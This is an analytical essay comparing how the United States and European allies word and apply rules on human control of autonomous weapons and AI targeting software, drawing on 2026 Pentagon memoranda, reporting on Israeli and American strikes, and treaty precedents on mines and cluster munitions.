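Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a ten-kilometre square for enemy air-defence radars of a certain model, and gives it 20 minutes. After eight minutes, jamming cuts the radio link. Four minutes later the drone finds a radar that no person has seen. The drone's designers had to decide in advance whether it should attack or fly home.

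| Country | Key wording | May the drone attack? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, if senior officials have approved the weapon for this use |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Probably, because limits set beforehand can count as involvement |
| France | No machine that acts fully autonomously | Only if the commander's limits make its autonomy partial |
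| Germany | Nothing "completely outside human control" | Only if a drone without a link still counts as under control |
| Netherlands | "Meaningful human control" | Probably, if control exercised during planning is enough |

The American text gives the clearest answer. It requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its approved time and area to stop or get input from its operator, and without a link the weapon can only stop. This drone is within both limits, so it may continue. The other four texts can each support either answer. Dutch government advisers argued in 2015 that people can exercise control when they plan an attack and choose the weapon, which would allow the drone to fire. A German lawyer could reasonably reply that people have control only if they can still change their minds afterwards.

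A cautious German programmer might therefore program the drone to return home while an American one let it attack, and both could show that they had followed national policy. But the texts don't prove that the two countries would choose differently, and Germany might approve the same drone as the United States.

Some allies have not yet chosen any wording. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, published Australian doctrine contains no standard for a commander who approves a strike that AI has recommended when the whole process takes less than 90 seconds.

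### What changed in Washington

American practice began to change before the main texts did. In early 2025 news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close the offices that worked on preventing civilian harm. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*, Washington has since removed many of the teams that did this work, including people who added current information about civilians to US intelligence. The coalition had lacked that kind of information at Mosul.

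The written policy on civilian harm remained in place after many of the people on the teams that carried it out had gone. The Pentagon's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memorandum dated 9 June, still lists the 2023 instruction on civilian harm among its references, though a citation doesn't show that anyone applies the instruction. An ally that compared only the texts would have seen no change.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the new AI strategy in a memorandum on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth ordered his AI office to get new models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. He also told officials to write "any lawful use", the permission that Anthropic refused to grant, into AI contracts within 180 days. A new board can waive requirements not set by statute,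 and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where he wants to remove obstacles.

That could weaken Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, not a statute. The directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Three senior officials would struggle to complete such a review, with realistic testing, in 30 days. But the strategy does not mention the directive, and most of the software it covers will never control a weapon.

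The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Under it, commanders stay responsible for lawful use, and no company may be able to disable or change a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

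Allies barely appear in either document. The memorandum calls for "interoperability" among American agencies and mentions allies only as recipients of American findings about threats from foreign AI. This is normal for a domestic order, but it leaves the officials rewriting the rules with no instruction to consider whether an ally's systems can work with the new rules.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised this problem in a letter to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update could create for American forces, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive since, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules on weapons.

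SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog, relays a Bloomberg story of 25 June about a revision to targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without disclosing it. According to the blog, commanders would supervise strikes that AI initiates and could veto them, instead of approving each one in advance. If this is accurate, it is a larger change than anything in the two public documents, but the doctrine is secret and the blog's summary is third-hand.

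Congress may also intervene. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has drafted rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while a shorter House text would require the Pentagon to update its directive. It is uncertain whether the full Congress will pass the Senate's rules.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to use these weapons. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, so allies may soon encounter far more American drones, whatever the new directive requires.

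### The cases for speed and for caution

The American argument starts from competition. Trump's memorandum accuses rivals of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, and Hegseth's strategy describes a race that the fastest side will win. If that is right, spending a year on extra safeguards could leave American forces facing better-equipped enemies. Delay would also keep older models in use when newer ones may be better at telling an ambulance from a missile launcher.

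A second argument concerns who has the authority to limit American forces. Congress, the president and the courts already set such limits, and voters can remove those who get it wrong. A company that writes its own limits into a contract is not accountable to any of them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents this as keeping lines of accountability clear. The argument is serious, and many European officials who distrust dependence on American suppliers would accept part of it.

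Its weakness is that a better general model may be worse at a particular military task. Thirty days is enough to install a model and run standard tests, but probably not to find out how the model performs on vehicles under trees or how often officers accept its mistakes. The strategy requires monthly reports on deployment speed but sets no similar measure for errors.

With American leadership, allies on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to agree on principles for the responsible use of AI, including NATO's. ICDS argues in its November brief that in Trump's second term, competition with China led the United States to set aside many of the concerns behind those principles. Europe, according to the brief, concentrates on adopting AI in a safe, transparent and accountable way and does not treat speed as an end in itself. The case for this is practical as well as moral, because a government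 that can't explain a strike to its parliament may have to withdraw from the coalition, and a faster ally would then lose its support.

But ICDS also urges Europeans to speed up, because Russia is their neighbour and they lag behind the United States. It treats Europe as a whole, although European governments differ. The British defence ministry, for example, has acknowledged that it has no protocols to track or investigate civilian harm because it has seen no evidence of such harm, according to Just Security's article on the Netherlands. British practice here isn't obviously more accountable than American practice.

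Allies that agree on everything else can still diverge if they install new models at different speeds. Suppose a company releases a new model every 60 days. American forces install each one after 30 days, and a careful European ally tests it for 90. On day 90, the ally installs the first model and the Americans install the second. For as long as this continues, the ally stays one version behind, and the two staffs never use the same model at the same time, even though their countries have bought the same product and may have the same rules.

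### One general's comparison

Evidence of what allies do is harder to find than evidence of what they have written. Israel is not a NATO member, but it fought Iran alongside the United States in 2026. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* quotes a European general who thinks Israel has let decision-support systems generate targets with more autonomy "than I would ever have been given". According to the article, American planners were astonished when their Israeli counterparts arrived with a bank of thousands of Iranian targets, each matched with munitions.

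The general was European, and he compared Israel with what he himself would have been allowed to do. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, retold this as a gap between Israel and anything the United States had permitted its own commanders, which he had not claimed.

One unnamed source is evidence that a senior allied officer noticed a difference large enough to mention. He may be right, but his remark doesn't show how large the gap was, whether law or custom had limited him, whether he had used the Israeli system himself, or how carefully people reviewed the targets the software proposed. The same general said his own side was moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped to reach 3,000. If he is right about both the difference and his own side's progress, the European side may be closing the gap.

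Other reporting emphasizes the military's rules more than its software. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems. People who knew the military's practices said it had greatly increased the number of civilian deaths it would accept in Gaza, and some argued that automation had made this easier.

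An Israeli source quoted by Hvylya said that AI can help a careful intelligence officer reduce harm, and can help one who cares less about harm produce more targets. Sylvia (2025) similarly emphasises an army's operating procedures over its tools. Two allies with identical software could therefore behave very differently, and comparing the software would not reveal the difference.

### Why the differences may matter less

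The opposite reading starts from the fact that all five countries accept the same basic legal limits on attacks, whether or not they have ratified the First Additional Protocol. The American directive requires compliance with the law of war, and the five AI principles it incorporates, adopted in 2020, closely resemble NATO's.

Much of the disagreement may be about vocabulary. Governments have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds that people routinely confuse the categories even within the American debate. In *The End of the Loop*, the American legal scholar DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt "meaningful human control", the phrase the Dutch already use, but new wording might not change any of the weapons themselves.

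Allies that use different words for human control may still accept nearly the same weapon, as the United States, Britain and the Netherlands have done for defending ships against missiles. American and British warships carry Phalanx, an automatic gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, and Dutch ships have long carried a similar gun called Goalkeeper.

The harshest American rhetoric has also not yet led to a visible difference in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Schogol of the website Task & Purpose that the US military was not using AI to replace humans, unlike China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. He is not neutral, and secret programmes may exist, but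 his description would fit most European policies.

However, a focus on weapons may be misplaced, because the largest change has been in decision-support software. Such software largely escapes the American review as long as an operator chooses each target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, according to the White House count cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). That is about one every four minutes, with officers supposedly reviewing each target. No policy on autonomous weapons shows whether a European staff would have approved as many.

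### Mines, cluster bombs and allies who disagree

Allies have fought together for decades under different treaties. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands have banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. The United States has joined neither ban, but it fought alongside all four countries in Afghanistan.

Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty lets members take part in operations with countries that have not joined. Members may not use the weapons themselves, or "expressly request" their use when the choice of munition is entirely up to the member. So a Dutch officer can ask an American battery to destroy a target and leave the choice of rocket to the Americans. The mine treaty has no equivalent article, so some members declared how they would interpret its ban on assistance.

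European allies now differ over these treaties too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty in late 2025 and early 2026 because of the threat from Russia, and Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. The German brigade in Lithuania therefore serves beside an army that may lay mines that German soldiers are forbidden to lay. Planners can manage this by assigning minelaying to Lithuanian engineers and marking the minefields on a shared map.

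This precedent is encouraging for AI, but it works partly because everyone can recognise a mine. A government can ban a munition by deleting it from the list of weapons its software may recommend, but it can't rule out insufficient human control that way, because a drone that complies with national policy may break it after an officer changes one setting.

Automation also complicates the old compromise. Suppose Dutch planning software ranks every available weapon and puts an American cluster rocket first, and a Dutch officer selects it. That looks like an express request, but it is probably lawful if the American crew can still choose another rocket, because the choice was not entirely Dutch. If the selection goes straight to the launcher, that defence is much weaker. The Dutch government would be wise to ensure that the software never offers its officers cluster munitions.

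### Telling wording from behaviour

An exercise could test how far national policy changes decisions. Teams of American and Dutch officers would judge the same 200 contacts under their own rules and with their own software, choosing each time to fire, hold fire or ask for more information. Each country would need two teams, so that the organisers could also measure disagreement within a country. If the two Dutch teams disagreed with each other as often as with the Americans, national policy would explain very little of the disagreement.

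Sample size matters when comparing how often two countries fire. Suppose the Americans fired at 60% of contacts and the Dutch at 50%. If each country were given a different set of 200 contacts, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 10 percentage points. Giving both countries the same contacts is better, because analysts can then study the cases where the two countries decided differently.

If a gap appeared, the organisers could swap only the rules, then only the software. If Dutch officers began to fire as often as the Americans once they had the American rules, the wording or the accompanying instructions would have made the difference. If they changed only when they received American software, the allies should look at its thresholds and default settings. If neither swap had any effect, training and habit would be the more likely cause, and rewriting the policies would not help much.

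Records from real operations would be stronger evidence, because officers may be more careful when an examiner is watching. Useful records would show how many minutes reviewers spent on each target, how many targets they refused, and how a system's settings changed after a new policy. For the United States, they would also show how many weapons the senior review had rejected or altered. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as sharing little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

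Casualty figures are a poor substitute for the exercise. A country that bombs cities under strict rules will probably still kill more civilians than one that patrols the sea under looser rules, and a ministry that does not look for civilian deaths will record few. The exercise would avoid both problems, though an ally that keeps its firing threshold secret might refuse to take part.
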